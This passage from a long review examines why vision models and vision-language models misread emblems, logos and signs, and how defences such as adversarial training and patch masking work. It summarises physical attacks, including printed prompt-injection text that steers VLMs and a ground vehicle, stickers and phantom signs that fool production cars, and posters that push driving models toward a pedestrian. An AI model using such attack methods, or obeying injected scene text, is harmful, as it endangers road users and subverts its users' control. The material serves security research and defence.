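In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), Firestone borrows a distinction from cognitive science. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), which applies the distinction to language models, describes competence as the internal knowledge behind an ability and performance as observable behaviour. A system can have the competence and still fail because of how it is tested. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work by Hu and Frank, who found that the incidental demands of a task can hide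 a model's abilities.

Researchers can also overestimate human ability. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that critics often hold machines to an inflated human standard without checking how well people would do on the same task. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) uses a case study to show how researchers can misinterpret results when they take human perception as the reference point.

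A developer could test this distinction on the ramen logo by adding the label "restaurant sign" and retraining only the last step of the network, which turns its internal measurements into scores. If the network could then tell new photographs of the logo from real no-entry signs, it must already have contained the information it needed, and the short list of labels was at fault. If it still confused them, the fault would be in the internal measurements. The network may have contained some of the needed information even for the stickered stop sign, because "Stop" came a close second in one photograph.

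The reply that a network has the information but fails to use it is useful to someone who wants to understand or repair the network, because information that is already there should be easier to use than information that is missing. It does not help people who depend on the output. If a drone fails to report the red cross on an ambulance, the crew are in the same danger whether the network lacked the information or did not use it. The distinction also applies to correct answers, since a network can reach them through a shortcut.

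### Who decides what an emblem means

Zhou and Firestone's case is most persuasive for pictures that have no correct label. "Bagel" is only a better or worse description of a golden blob that an algorithm produced, because the blob is not a photograph of anything. A photograph of a dog does have a correct label, because a dog was in front of the camera, whatever viewers call it.

An emblem differs from both because its meaning depends on human agreement. If every classifier started to label the no-entry sign "parking", the sign would still mean "no entry", because classifiers are not part of that agreement. The human reading is therefore correct by definition, and a machine that reads the emblem differently is wrong, even if it uses the same visual features as people and even if people can see why it went wrong.

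A person who doesn't know the convention, or who sees the emblem for only 63 milliseconds, can be wrong by the same standard as a machine. The errors of Elsayed's participants are therefore no evidence that a machine's misreading of an emblem is acceptable, though they do show that a hurried human observer is an imperfect safeguard.

People can also agree on signs that only machines read. For example, nobody reads a barcode by eye, but it has a correct reading because people wrote the specification. Adding such a code to an emblem would change what machines have to detect, but people would still decide what it meant.

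The convention is less help when an emblem is damaged, because it sets no exact limit on how far a red cross can fade, or how much of it mud can cover, before it stops being recognisable. Researchers would have to show pictures of damaged emblems to people who know the emblem and give them time to decide. If nearly everyone still recognised it, a machine that missed it would be wrong, but if people were evenly split, there would be no agreed reading to judge the machine against.

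## Whether models with broad knowledge read emblems more as people do

The three views make different predictions about vision-language models, which are trained on much of the internet's text and pictures. If the world-knowledge view is right, these models should misread emblems less often than older classifiers do. On the learned-patterns view, extra knowledge will help only where it changes the patterns a model relies on, and it may add new ones. If researchers have overstated the gap between people and machines, the results should depend heavily on how researchers pose the question.

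One way to compare these predictions is to alter a single detail of a familiar marking and ask about that detail. A person or model that relies on memory will describe the usual version, while one that looks at the marking can answer correctly even without having seen it before.

### A shoe with four stripes

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) showed models pictures of shoes with a four-striped version of the Adidas logo, which normally has three stripes, and asked how many stripes there were. Their logo pictures covered two shoe brands and three makes of car. They used image generators to make the changes and had to review every picture by hand, because one generator, asked for an Audi with five rings, often drew the usual four.

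The team also added a leg to animals, added or removed a star or stripe on national flags, changed one piece on a chessboard, and added or removed a row or column on game boards. They altered six well-known optical illusions so that the famous answer became wrong, and drew grids of dots or tally marks in which one cell broke the pattern. The questions used neutral wording, so a question about Nike's swoosh asked about "stylized curves".

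The five models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, all from 2025. On 66 unaltered pictures, every model identified every subject and gave the right count. The next table shows their results on the test pictures.

| Subject | Correct answers | Answers that matched the expected version |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 2.12% | 94.14% |
| Logos | 6.13% | 92.99% |
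| Flags | 9.25% | 88.92% |
| Chess pieces | 26.25% | 67.92% |
| Game boards | 2.26% | 93.45% |
| Optical illusions | 50.87% | 49.05% |
| Patterned grids | 22.44% | 43.45% |
| Average | 17.05% | 75.70% |

The average includes the illusions, which were yes-or-no questions. Half of these used the original pictures, so the score of 50.87% on them is about what guessing would give. Without the illusions, the average falls to 11.4%. The grids did not exist before the experiment, so no model could have remembered them, and their "expected version" is the pattern in the surrounding cells. Models evidently fill in what the rest of a picture leads them to expect, as well as what they know from training.

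Accuracy was 17.57% on shoe logos and 0.44% on car logos. Size may explain part of this difference, since a car's badge takes up little of the photograph. But higher resolution raised accuracy across all the subjects only from 15.43% (384 pixels along the longer side) to 18.28% (1,152 pixels).

The models also did poorly on yes-or-no questions. When the researchers showed them a five-legged puma and asked whether it was an animal with four legs, or asked the equivalent question about another subject, the models were right 25.11% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. In the counting task, telling them to answer only from what was visible raised their accuracy by 1.87 percentage points, and asking them to double-check raised it by 2.70.

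Vo and colleagues put the questions to o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet five times. On average, the models gave their most frequent answer in 92.79% of runs and rated their confidence at 91.25%, but only 17.89% of their answers were correct. Repeating the question or asking the model to rate its confidence would have exposed few of these errors.

A model that miscounts the stripes on the four-striped shoe can still read the emblem correctly by naming Adidas, and a person who glances at the shoe will probably think of Adidas too. Such errors matter where one detail changes the meaning, as with the flags of Australia and New Zealand, which differ mainly in the number and colour of their stars. They also matter when someone has to tell a genuine emblem from an imitation, because a model that reports the usual version will miss the difference.

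### How people do on the same pictures

Vo and colleagues tested 78 people, but only on the animals, so their study has no human score for logos or flags. Each person saw ten pictures for a fixed time and then counted the legs. Half the pictures were altered, and the table gives the results for those.

| Viewing time | Correct answers | Answers that gave the usual number |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 50.00% | 34.44% |
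| 0.5 seconds | 70.00% | 17.50% |
| 1 second | 82.86% | 14.29% |
| 2 seconds | 93.75% | 5.00% |

People who saw the animal for a fifth of a second gave the usual number about a third of the time. They seem to share the models' bias toward the usual number, and a longer look lets them correct it. Elsayed and colleagues similarly found that people resist adversarial changes much better when they have time. The models did far worse than even the group with the least time, although they had no time limit on viewing the picture.

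*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the missing human evidence. It used 554 pairs of pictures, each with an ordinary version and one that showed an unusual number of some part of the subject. The pictures included flags, symbols and logos such as Starbucks'. For each picture, 25 people saw it for a few seconds and then chose among four answers. The most popular answer was right for 98.9% of the ordinary pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones.

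These scores slightly overstate how accurate each person is, because they come from a majority vote. If each person were right only 70% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority of a group of 25 would still be right about 98% of the time. The vote is good evidence that people can see the changes, but it doesn't show how often one person would miss them.

### Models from 2026

The five models in the first study are now old, but Alzahrani and colleagues tested 16, ten of them from 2026. On average, the models correctly answered 91.6% of questions about ordinary pictures and 49.5% of those about altered ones. Guessing would give 25%. When they were wrong about an altered picture, they gave the usual number 77% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on altered ones. Google's open model Gemma 4 31B scored higher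 on the altered pictures, at 64.6%.

The scores of 17.05% and 49.5% come from different tests, so the gap between them does not measure a year's progress. The newer test uses different pictures, offers a choice of four answers and keeps most counts small. It is also a limited guide to the best systems of 2026, because 14 of the 16 models were open ones that ran on a single graphics processor, and the main test had step-by-step reasoning switched off.

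In its tests, models got 78% of the altered flags right, one of the best results for any category. They had trouble with symbols even before any alteration, getting 66% of the ordinary versions right and 54% of the altered ones. When a part was missing, models gave the usual number 64% to 67% of the time, compared with 22% to 36% when there was an extra part. An emblem with a missing piece is therefore more likely to pass for normal than one with an added piece.

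Vo and colleagues later ran their own test on two newer models. GPT-5 averaged 30.72% and xAI's Grok 4 averaged 17.71%. GPT-5 scored 84.72% on chess pieces, but only 25.83% on flags and 14.95% on logos.

It is unclear whether larger models are more prone to this error. Vo and colleagues compared two sizes of each of two open models and found that the larger size gave the expected answer more often in both. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, the rate rose from 52.56% to 67.94%. They suggest that models with more knowledge are also more biased. But in the newer study, larger models mostly did better than smaller ones of the same family, with Gemma 3 the exception, so the amount of knowledge is probably not the whole explanation.

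### Where the correct answer gets lost

A vision-language model usually has three parts. A vision encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, a projector converts them into the form that a language model takes as input, and the language model writes the answer. To find out which part caused the errors, Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the vision encoder in LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model. The classifier could tell four-legged from five-legged animals 95.26% of the time. The complete model was right 49.71% of the time, and it answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals.

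This test is close to the one suggested earlier for the ramen logo, and it showed that the information was already in the model. Even at the last layer of the language model, just before the answer, a simple classifier could recover the right number 89.08% of the time. The comparison favours the classifier, which had thousands of training examples for this one distinction, and the language model is tiny by current standards. Even so, poor visual perception alone can't explain the error. The complete model's own accuracy rose to 65.52% on plain rectangles, which have no usual number.

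Alzahrani and colleagues found signs of the same thing in two other open models. When they answered correctly, one model gave 35.2% more weight to the part of the picture it had to count, and the other gave 19.6% more. The researchers then raised that weight in all 14 open models. Accuracy on altered pictures rose by only 3.3 points, so misplaced attention explains at most a small part of the problem, unless a better way of redirecting attention would raise accuracy further.

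The background does much to trigger the expected answer. When Vo and colleagues removed it, average accuracy rose by 21.09 points to 38.14%, and the share of expected answers fell from 75.70% to 35.12%. For flags and other drawn subjects, this meant changing the design to look less like the original. Alzahrani and colleagues similarly blurred everything except the parts to be counted, but gained only 4.3 points. They point out that a leg or a feather can still reveal which animal it belongs to.

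Knowledge of the surroundings corrected the reading in the causal model of the red disc but spoiled it here, and the same formula shows how. Suppose a shoe has four stripes, and someone who has seen its familiar shape believes that 99% of such shoes have three stripes and 1% have four.

| How closely they look | How much better the picture fits four stripes than three | Resulting chance of four stripes |
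|---|---|---|
| A glance | 2 times | 2% |
| A careful look | 1,000 times | 91% |

The knowledge is the same in both rows. The reading follows the expectation after a glance but the picture after a careful look. A model that knows a great deal about emblems can therefore misread one because of that knowledge if it gives the picture too little weight.

These results count against the simplest form of the world-knowledge view, in which adding knowledge removes the errors. All five models in the first study had learned how many stripes an Adidas logo has. The learned-patterns view explains the errors more easily. A familiar shoe predicts the answer "three" in almost all the training data, but the question is about the stripes, so the shoe meets Geirhos and colleagues' definition of a shortcut. Training on language seems to have made models use shape more as people do, as the previous tests on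 cats and elephants suggested, but it also seems to have given them new shortcuts like this one.

Defenders of the world-knowledge view can reasonably reply that people know more about Adidas shoes than that they have three stripes. People also know that counterfeiters copy the shoes and that the wrong number of stripes is a classic sign of a fake, so they know to check. Most of these models could probably explain how to spot a counterfeit shoe if asked, in which case they have the knowledge but fail to use it. None of these studies ran the more direct test proposed earlier, in which a model works out who put a marking there and why before reading it.

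### Words that people can read and models cannot

Models relied too much on prior knowledge in the logo experiments, but in another study they failed to use knowledge that would have helped. For *Visible Yet Unreadable*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) printed the first half of 100 eight-letter English words in red and the second half in green, then overlaid the halves. "Hardware" became a red "hard" and a green "ware" in the same place. They also cut up the characters in 100 four-character Chinese idioms and joined pieces of different characters together.

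The ten human participants, each a native reader of the script in question, read everything correctly. The models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Under the most favourable of several prompts, the highest scores were 5.2% on the idioms, by Claude Opus 4.1, and 20% on the English words, by GPT-5. Across all prompts, the models together read "keyboard" correctly 55.6% of the time and never read "hardware" correctly.

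The design of the test explains part of this gap. The English prompts told the models to answer without "explanation or thinking", and the more detailed one described the halves of the word as "diagonally fused", though one lay on top of the other. The models also couldn't use a program to keep only the red parts of the picture, which would probably have recovered most of the first half. A perfect score from ten people is also weak evidence that everyone finds these words easy.

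The models surely knew the word "hardware" and many of the idioms. A person who sees a tangle of red and green letters can guess that two things are printed on top of each other, and then look for each separately. This is a simple case of reading a marking by working out how it was made, an ability that Lake and colleagues built into their handwriting program. The equivalent for emblems would be reading a sign painted over another sign, or one that shows through netting.

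### Brand names that are not written in the logo

Knowledge can also lead a model to report something that isn't in a picture. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Map Logos to Text via Semantic Entanglement*, asked models what text they could see in logos, some of which had none. The four main models were OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large version of Qwen3-VL and the older open model LLaVA-1.6.

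| Model | Text read correctly in logos made only of text | Reported text in logos that have none |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 99.80% | 52.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.80% | 54.31% |
| Qwen3-VL | 99.80% | 55.61% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 99.50% | 66.13% |

When shown only McDonald's golden arches, for example, models tended to answer "McDonald's" and often reported that the word was visible. Telling them to extract only visible text did not stop this. The logo's colour made little difference, but circular logos caused slightly more errors than irregular ones. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because many famous car badges are round.

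In LLaVA-1.6, the only model whose internals the researchers could examine, much of the error came from a small part of the projector's output. The projector turns each piece of the picture into a long list of numbers. When the researchers set the 32 positions most closely linked to the error to zero, the rate at which the model reported text in wordless logos fell by 29.6 points, and its accuracy on real text fell by 3.2 points. Setting 32 random positions to zero changed almost nothing. The numbers that identify a brand's symbol seem to overlap with those that represent its written name, so the language model has trouble telling which one the picture contained.

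Li and colleagues did not test people. Someone in a hurry who was shown the arches and asked "What does it say?" might well answer "McDonald's" too, though few would insist they had seen the letters. The error is also less serious for emblems than it seems, because a model that wrongly reports seeing the words "Red Cross" on a plain red cross has still identified the emblem.

Filling in missing parts might help with a damaged emblem, but there seems to be a limit. Li and colleagues distorted the logos in nine ways. The models still scored above 90% when the logos were blurred, flipped or rotated, but only between 50.6% and 59.1% when black rectangles covered parts of them. The scores measure both whether a model read real text and whether it avoided inventing text, so they don't show how often it failed to recognise the brand. Still, they suggest that mud on part of an emblem could hinder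 these models more than a poor camera would.

### Labels and instructions in the scene

Training on language makes models vulnerable to typographic attacks, which mislead them with words placed in the scene. In the best-known example, from 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues attached a label with the word "iPod" to an apple, and CLIP, an early vision-language model, classified it as an iPod.

CLIP learned by matching pictures from the web with their captions. A photograph of a shop often shows the shop's name, and the caption often repeats it, so written words are excellent clues to the right caption. Suppose a photograph shows an apple with a paper label that reads "iPod" but doesn't hide the fruit. The fruit's shape and colour give the caption "apple" a score of 4, and the written word gives the caption "iPod" a score of 6. Softmax converts these scores to 12% for "apple" and 88% for "iPod".

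A person reads the same label as somebody's claim about the apple and can see that it is false, whereas CLIP processes the word as just another feature associated with certain captions.

Words can also strengthen an expectation the model already has. Vo and colleagues wrote the subject's name above each picture, such as "Adidas" above the four-striped shoe. Average accuracy fell from 17.05% to 12.56%, and the two OpenAI reasoning models lost the most, more than 6 points each.

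Newer models can follow instructions, so an attacker can do more than make them mislabel an object. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that a model processes, so that the model obeys them instead of its user. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, placed printed text where a camera would see it. The attacker in their study had no access to the model's internal parameters and didn't know what the user would ask. Across ten models, the attack worked 70% to 98% of the time in simulated environments. On an unmanned ground vehicle with a camera, it worked more than 80% of the time, including when the distance, lighting and angle of the text varied. The attack counted as successful when the model's output served the attacker's purpose, which doesn't necessarily lead to a crash or other physical harm.

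The "Proceed" sign that could direct a self-driving model through an occupied crosswalk is the same kind of attack. These attacks are much easier to make than the stickers on the stop sign, which required a calculated pattern. The attacker writes words that people can read, and the attack depends on the model reading them too.

Developers can't simply train models to ignore words, because many legitimate markings, such as stop signs and the word "ambulance" on a van, use them to inform drivers. The model has to judge which words come from someone with the authority to give the instruction. This requires knowing who makes markings and why, as the world-knowledge view emphasises, so the view has a strong case on this point.

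Some markings, such as the logos in *SLANT*, steer models without containing relevant words or images. Ling and colleagues describe later work on "web artifacts", symbols and patterns that happened to appear alongside certain content in the web pages used for training. These can cause the same mistakes in many different models, even though they seem unrelated to the answer. A person could have guessed which error LoSA's elephant logo would cause, but may be unable to guess a web artifact's effect by looking at it. This is a problem for Zhou and Firestone's conjecture that people can usually see what a visible attack will do.

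### Zooming in and thinking longer

The most hopeful reply to all this is that the models answered after little analysis and would do better with more. Just as a person unsure about a badge steps closer, a model can crop the picture, enlarge part of it or reason through the question before answering.

Some evidence supports this. Vo and colleagues tested o4-mini in ChatGPT, where it could write small programs to crop and enlarge pictures. When it did so, it was right 51.59% of the time on average, and 68.75% of the time on logos. It was more accurate the longer it spent using these tools. But it used them for only 29.66% of all questions and 10.87% of logo questions, so its overall accuracy was 25.08%, compared with 23.18% without tools. The logo figure also rests on only about 15 questions, and o4-mini may have used its tools mainly when the change was easy to notice.

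Three models trained to point at each object before counting it averaged 36.02%, and one of them has only two billion parameters. When the largest pointed at the legs of the altered animals, it counted them correctly 90.11% of the time, but pointing barely helped with logos, where it was right 9.46% of the time. Stripes and interlocking rings may be harder to pick out one by one than legs.

As models reasoned longer without tools, their accuracy rose to about 40% on the questions studied and then fell. The share of familiar answers fell throughout, so the models that reasoned longest were avoiding the familiar answer but often giving another wrong one. This is only a correlation. Models may reason longest about the pictures they find hardest, in which case the extra reasoning didn't cause the decline. On 36.1% of the questions, o3 did no reasoning before it answered.

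Alzahrani and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison by testing four open models from 2026 with reasoning on and off. Reasoning raised accuracy on altered pictures by 3.8 points. Across all 16 models, a warning that some pictures had unusual counts raised accuracy on altered pictures from 49.5% to 53.8%. People did equally well with and without the warning.

A stronger hint can help some models much more. Vo and colleagues gave two models examples of ordinary and altered animals and told them that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.52% to 60.81%, but o4-mini's rose only from 0.18% to 8.30%, and its written reasoning sometimes included doubts about whether the examples were labelled correctly. This kind of hint has little practical use with emblems, because anyone who could give it would already know which emblem was wrong.

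The ceiling may also be out of date. AnotherWrapper (2026), a website that collects benchmark results, lists a score of 83.6% for ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro on a test it calls "Vlmsarebiased", presumably the one by Vo and colleagues. The figure is second-hand, and comparing it fairly with 17.05% requires knowing whether the model used tools and which questions it answered. The pictures and answers have been public since 2025, so the developer could also have trained the model on them or on similar ones. If the score is sound, models can learn to overcome this particular error.

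The harder problem is getting a model to look closely when nothing seems wrong, which is also hard for a person looking at a good forgery. A developer whose system handles only a few emblems could avoid this problem by making the system enlarge every emblem it finds and check each part against a written description. The system would catch a fourth stripe without any common sense, because the developer had already decided what to check. It would be less effective against changes that nobody had anticipated.

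## Whether such markings work in the field and against defended systems

In most experiments so far, the researchers chose the model, camera and distance, and the model had no defences. A real adversary would rarely control any of these. People who see a practical danger point out that printed patterns have fooled classifiers since 2016, and that a pattern designed for one model often fools another. Sceptics reply that attackers rarely know which system they face, that distance and weather blur fine patterns, and that paint or a tarpaulin would often work just as well. Trials with production cars and a drone have tested parts of both arguments, but almost none of the evidence comes from military systems in use.

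### Signs in front of production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) extended the method behind *Rogue Signs* and *DARTS*, and claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial recognition system. The team had only black-box access to that system, but reported that the altered signs fooled it consistently in real driving conditions. This one success shows that such an attack is possible, but not how common the weakness is.

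In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four unnamed car models from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. They reproduced three published attacks, including Eykholt and colleagues' stop-sign stickers. On the kind of research sign-recognition models the attacks were designed for, the reproductions succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time, about as well as the originals or better, so poor copying is unlikely to explain the results on the cars.

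The attacks were meant to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit. Wang and colleagues tried 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and the research model used to design the attack, and 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Since 6.67% of 30 is two, the other two combinations must have worked every time. An attacker who happened to face one of the vulnerable cars would therefore have a completely reliable attack, although sceptics can still cite the 28 failures.

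The failures are probably due in part to how these cars store signs. Once the system detects a sign, it keeps the type and location in memory until the car has passed it. To hide a sign, an attacker therefore has to prevent detection at every moment when the system might detect it, whereas a phantom sign has to be detected only once. Suppose there are ten such moments, all independent. A marking that hides the sign with a probability of 90% at each moment hides it throughout only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time, while a phantom sign with a 10% probability of detection at each moment succeeds 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% of the time. When Wang and colleagues accounted for this memory, some hiding attacks with published success rates of 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access.

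The earlier team's road tests covered only hiding signs. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the earlier work, tested phantom signs. These are patterns that look like logos or graffiti to people but that a recognition system reports as road signs. The attack succeeded 97% of the time against the systems in cars from two leading brands, with two types of sign. Its average success rate in physical tests across different distances, angles and lighting was 83.3%.

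These results don't contradict the earlier failures, because a car that remembers signs should be easier to fool with a phantom than with a hidden sign. The ramen logo had already produced a phantom by accident. Ma and colleagues also asked people what they saw, which few earlier teams had done. 68% of participants recognised the traffic sign that a rival method's designs were supposed to disguise, so a car that reported a sign there would have agreed with most of them.

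### Patterns that carry over between models

An attacker who cannot inspect the target has to design the marking using a substitute model and hope that it also fools the target. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study of military uses by the American research organisation RAND, measured how much less effective an attack is when the attacker knows less about the target. They trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs mentioned earlier, and attacked it with the one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues. The classifier was 73% accurate on unaltered photographs.

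| What the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the parameters | 8% |
| The training pictures and the network's design | 10% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training pictures only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

The attacker's success rate was only ten percentage points lower without any knowledge of the classifier. But the attacker in this experiment could alter every pixel of the image file, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 is so uniform that any substitute model will resemble the target. They warn that the figures will vary from system to system.

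*Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack in conditions closer to a real situation. It used a driving simulator and three open models that describe the road and recommend what to do. In one scenario, a car travelling at 30 km/h approached a pedestrian on a crosswalk, and a patterned poster on a bus shelter was meant to make the model recommend driving on. The table shows how often each poster succeeded.

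| Poster designed for | Tested on Dolphins | Tested on OmniDrive | Tested on LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

The poster designed for LeapVAD worked slightly better against OmniDrive than against LeapVAD itself. In a second scenario, where a billboard was meant to steer a car on a highway towards a concrete barrier, posters designed for one model succeeded against others 61.7% to 74.3% of the time. Even against the combined predictions of several models, the attack succeeded 58% to 64% of the time. These results fit the argument by Ilyas and colleagues that models share non-robust features.

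The simulated conditions were easy for the attacker, however. The posters had to withstand shifts of only five pixels and brightness changes of 10%, and the simulation left out the effects of printing, rain and dirt. Fernandez and colleagues ran each pairing five times per scenario. They also recorded the models' output without a poster but do not report how often it was unsafe, so it is unclear how many of the unsafe recommendations the posters caused.

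### A Jeep filmed from the air

Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep Wrangler around a remote property, with printed patches on the vehicle and along its route, while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They had complete knowledge of the three detectors they attacked. Patches added digitally to the detectors' own image collections reduced detection almost to zero.

The effect of the printed patches depended on the camera's height. In footage from about 100 feet up, a patch could make a detector report the Jeep as two separate objects. Higher up, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern and the effect disappeared. Zhang and colleagues estimate that at the distances of real military surveillance, an attacker would need a patch at least the size of a football field, which might be possible for a building but not for a vehicle.

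The experiment was small, dates from around 2022, and used detectors that had no label for a Jeep. One often classified the Jeep as a building even without a patch. The basic point about distance is still hard to dispute, because a pattern that the camera can't resolve can't influence the detector. But the limit depends on the camera as well as its height. A sharper lens that let a detector recognise smaller vehicles would also resolve smaller patches.

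*The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports that its printed patterns still worked to some extent in road-sign tests from various distances and angles. The team printed them on A4 paper, which is much smaller than real signs, so the distances do not translate directly to a road.

A 2024 experiment from the Dutch research organisation TNO seems at first to contradict the drone test. In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf used videos of seven military vehicles, a pickup truck and an SUV, filmed from 1,000 to 4,500 metres away. They calculated one faint pattern from the footage at 1,500 metres and applied it to the footage at every other distance. On daytime infrared video, the pattern cut the detector's average precision, a score for how well it finds and correctly labels objects, from 0.55 to 0.07. Random noise of the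 same strength had almost no effect.

However, Van Lier and colleagues laid this pattern over each entire video frame, not just on the vehicles. In practice, an attacker would need access to the camera or its data stream, as well as full knowledge of the detector, to do this. Distance to the vehicle didn't blur the pattern because it never passed through the lens. The experiment is therefore evidence about hacking a camera feed, not about painting an emblem on a vehicle.

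### Paint, tarpaulins and other easy alternatives

A calculated marking may also not be worth the trouble for an attacker. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Justin Gilmer and colleagues, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, which concluded that many of the attackers researchers had imagined were unrealistic or contrived. The study by Zhang and colleagues adds two examples of crude methods that did well.

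One study involved radar images, which can show vehicles at night and through vegetation. Zhang and colleagues simulated a cheap metal reflector, one foot wide, at the centre of each vehicle. The detector's average precision fell from 57% to 32%, but retraining it on such images restored its precision to 56%. The other study involved software that identifies speakers by voice. A sophisticated adversarial attack lowered its accuracy from 82% to 70%, but simply reducing the recording's sampling rate lowered it to 32%.

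The equivalent for a marking is to cover it. A tarpaulin over an emblem hides it from every model, in any weather and from any distance, without a substitute model or a calculated pattern. This is a strong argument against using elaborate attacks just to hide something.

The argument is weaker when the attacker needs people to keep reading the marking correctly. A guard will notice a tarpaulin over an emblem, but may not notice a few odd stickers on it. The argument also doesn't rule out phantom markings, which were easier to achieve in the tests on production cars. Zhang and colleagues concluded that these attacks pose less risk than academic papers imply, but that conclusion applies only to hiding objects, because they left decoys and other false detections for future work.

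### Letting several frames vote

Video gives a system many chances to read a marking. A designer might have it label 11 frames separately and report the label that wins at least six. If a marking fools each frame with probability *p*, and the frames are independent, the chance that it fools the vote is:

> sum over *k* from 6 to 11 of C(11, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)¹¹⁻ᵏ

C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* frames out of 11. Voting lowers the marking's success rate from 30% to about 8% when *p* = 0.3, but raises it from 60% to about 75% when *p* = 0.6.

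Consecutive frames are not independent, however. They come a fraction of a second apart, from almost the same angle and in the same light, so a pattern that fools the model in one frame will probably fool it in the next. Suppose a marking fools the model in 90% of frames on approaches when the light is right, and in none on the others. The table compares this with the independent case.

| Frames fooled on average | Vote fooled if frames are independent | Vote fooled if success depends on the light |
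|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8% | 33% |
| 60% | 75% | 67% |

A marking can have a 30% success rate because it works almost every time on a third of approaches. In that case, more frames from the same approach would hardly help, but frames from a different angle might.

Zhang and colleagues calculate that even a patch that hid a vehicle in 99% of frames would reveal it about once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second, assuming, as they note, that errors are uncorrelated. If the failures cluster instead, a vehicle could stay hidden for minutes and then be visible for several seconds when the drone turns. In simulator tests by Fernandez and colleagues, posters designed for another model influenced 64.7% to 79.4% of frames during the approach to the crosswalk. Because this is more than half the frames, a majority vote across frames would tend to favour the attacker.

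### Training on attacked pictures

Adversarial training tries to make each frame harder to fool by including attacks in the training. Standard training chooses the model's weights, θ, to make the average loss low on ordinary pictures. Adversarial training makes it low on the worst version of each picture:

> min over θ of the average over ( *x*, *y* ) of [ max over allowed δ of L( θ, *x* + δ, *y* ) ]

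Here *x* is a training picture, *y* is its correct label, and L is the loss. The inner part searches for the change δ that raises the loss most, within a limit set by the developer. The outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. Repeating both steps throughout training makes it much slower than usual.

The toy emblem program from earlier shows why adversarial training can work. The program relied on an average difference in brightness of only 0.06, which a faint grain could reverse. Adversarial training would push it towards pixels inside the dark emblem and on the white background, where the difference might be 0.8. The same grain would reduce that difference only to 0.7.

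Results on photographs are much less complete. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson and colleagues reported about 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255, which they described as a record. Without attacks, the best classifiers get nearly every CIFAR-10 picture right. Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that with further scaling, accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, about the same as for people, because some of the altered pictures no longer look like their original labels.

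Any protection from adversarial training covers only the kind of change that the developer included. A model that resists faint image noise may still fail when someone adds a bold sticker. Developers can train on stickers too, but they then have to guess which sizes and positions an attacker will choose.

### Covering part of the picture

Certified masking aims to guarantee that no patch up to a certain size can change the label, whatever the patch's pattern. A well-known version is PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal published in 2022.

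Divide a photograph of a stop sign into nine squares, and suppose that an attacker's sticker fits inside the central one. The program makes nine copies of the photograph, blanks a different square in each, and classifies them all. Each cell below gives the label when that square is blank:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Speed limit | Speed limit | Speed limit |
| Centre | Speed limit | **Stop** | Speed limit |
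| Bottom | Speed limit | Speed limit | Speed limit |

Only the copy with a blank centre is free of the sticker, so its label would lose a majority vote by eight to one. Instead of taking a vote, the program retests each copy whose label differs from the majority. It keeps the first square blank and blanks a second one, trying all nine positions in turn. In the copy with the blank centre, the sticker is already covered, so the label is "stop" every time and the program accepts it.

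A copy with a wrong minority label fails the same test. Suppose that eight copies are labelled "stop" and only the copy with a blank top left corner is labelled "speed limit". When the second mask covers the centre of that copy, it hides the sticker and the label changes to "stop". The program therefore rejects the minority label and keeps the majority's. If all nine copies have the same label from the start, that label must be right, because the sticker is hidden in one of them.

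This reasoning holds only if the classifier labels the clean photograph correctly with any one or two squares masked. Developers can check this in advance by testing 9 single masks and 36 pairs. If a photograph passes, no pattern inside any one square can change the final label. In practice, the masks overlap so that one of them will also cover a sticker that lies across two squares. Masks 75 pixels wide that move 38 pixels at a time will fully cover any patch up to 38 pixels wide.

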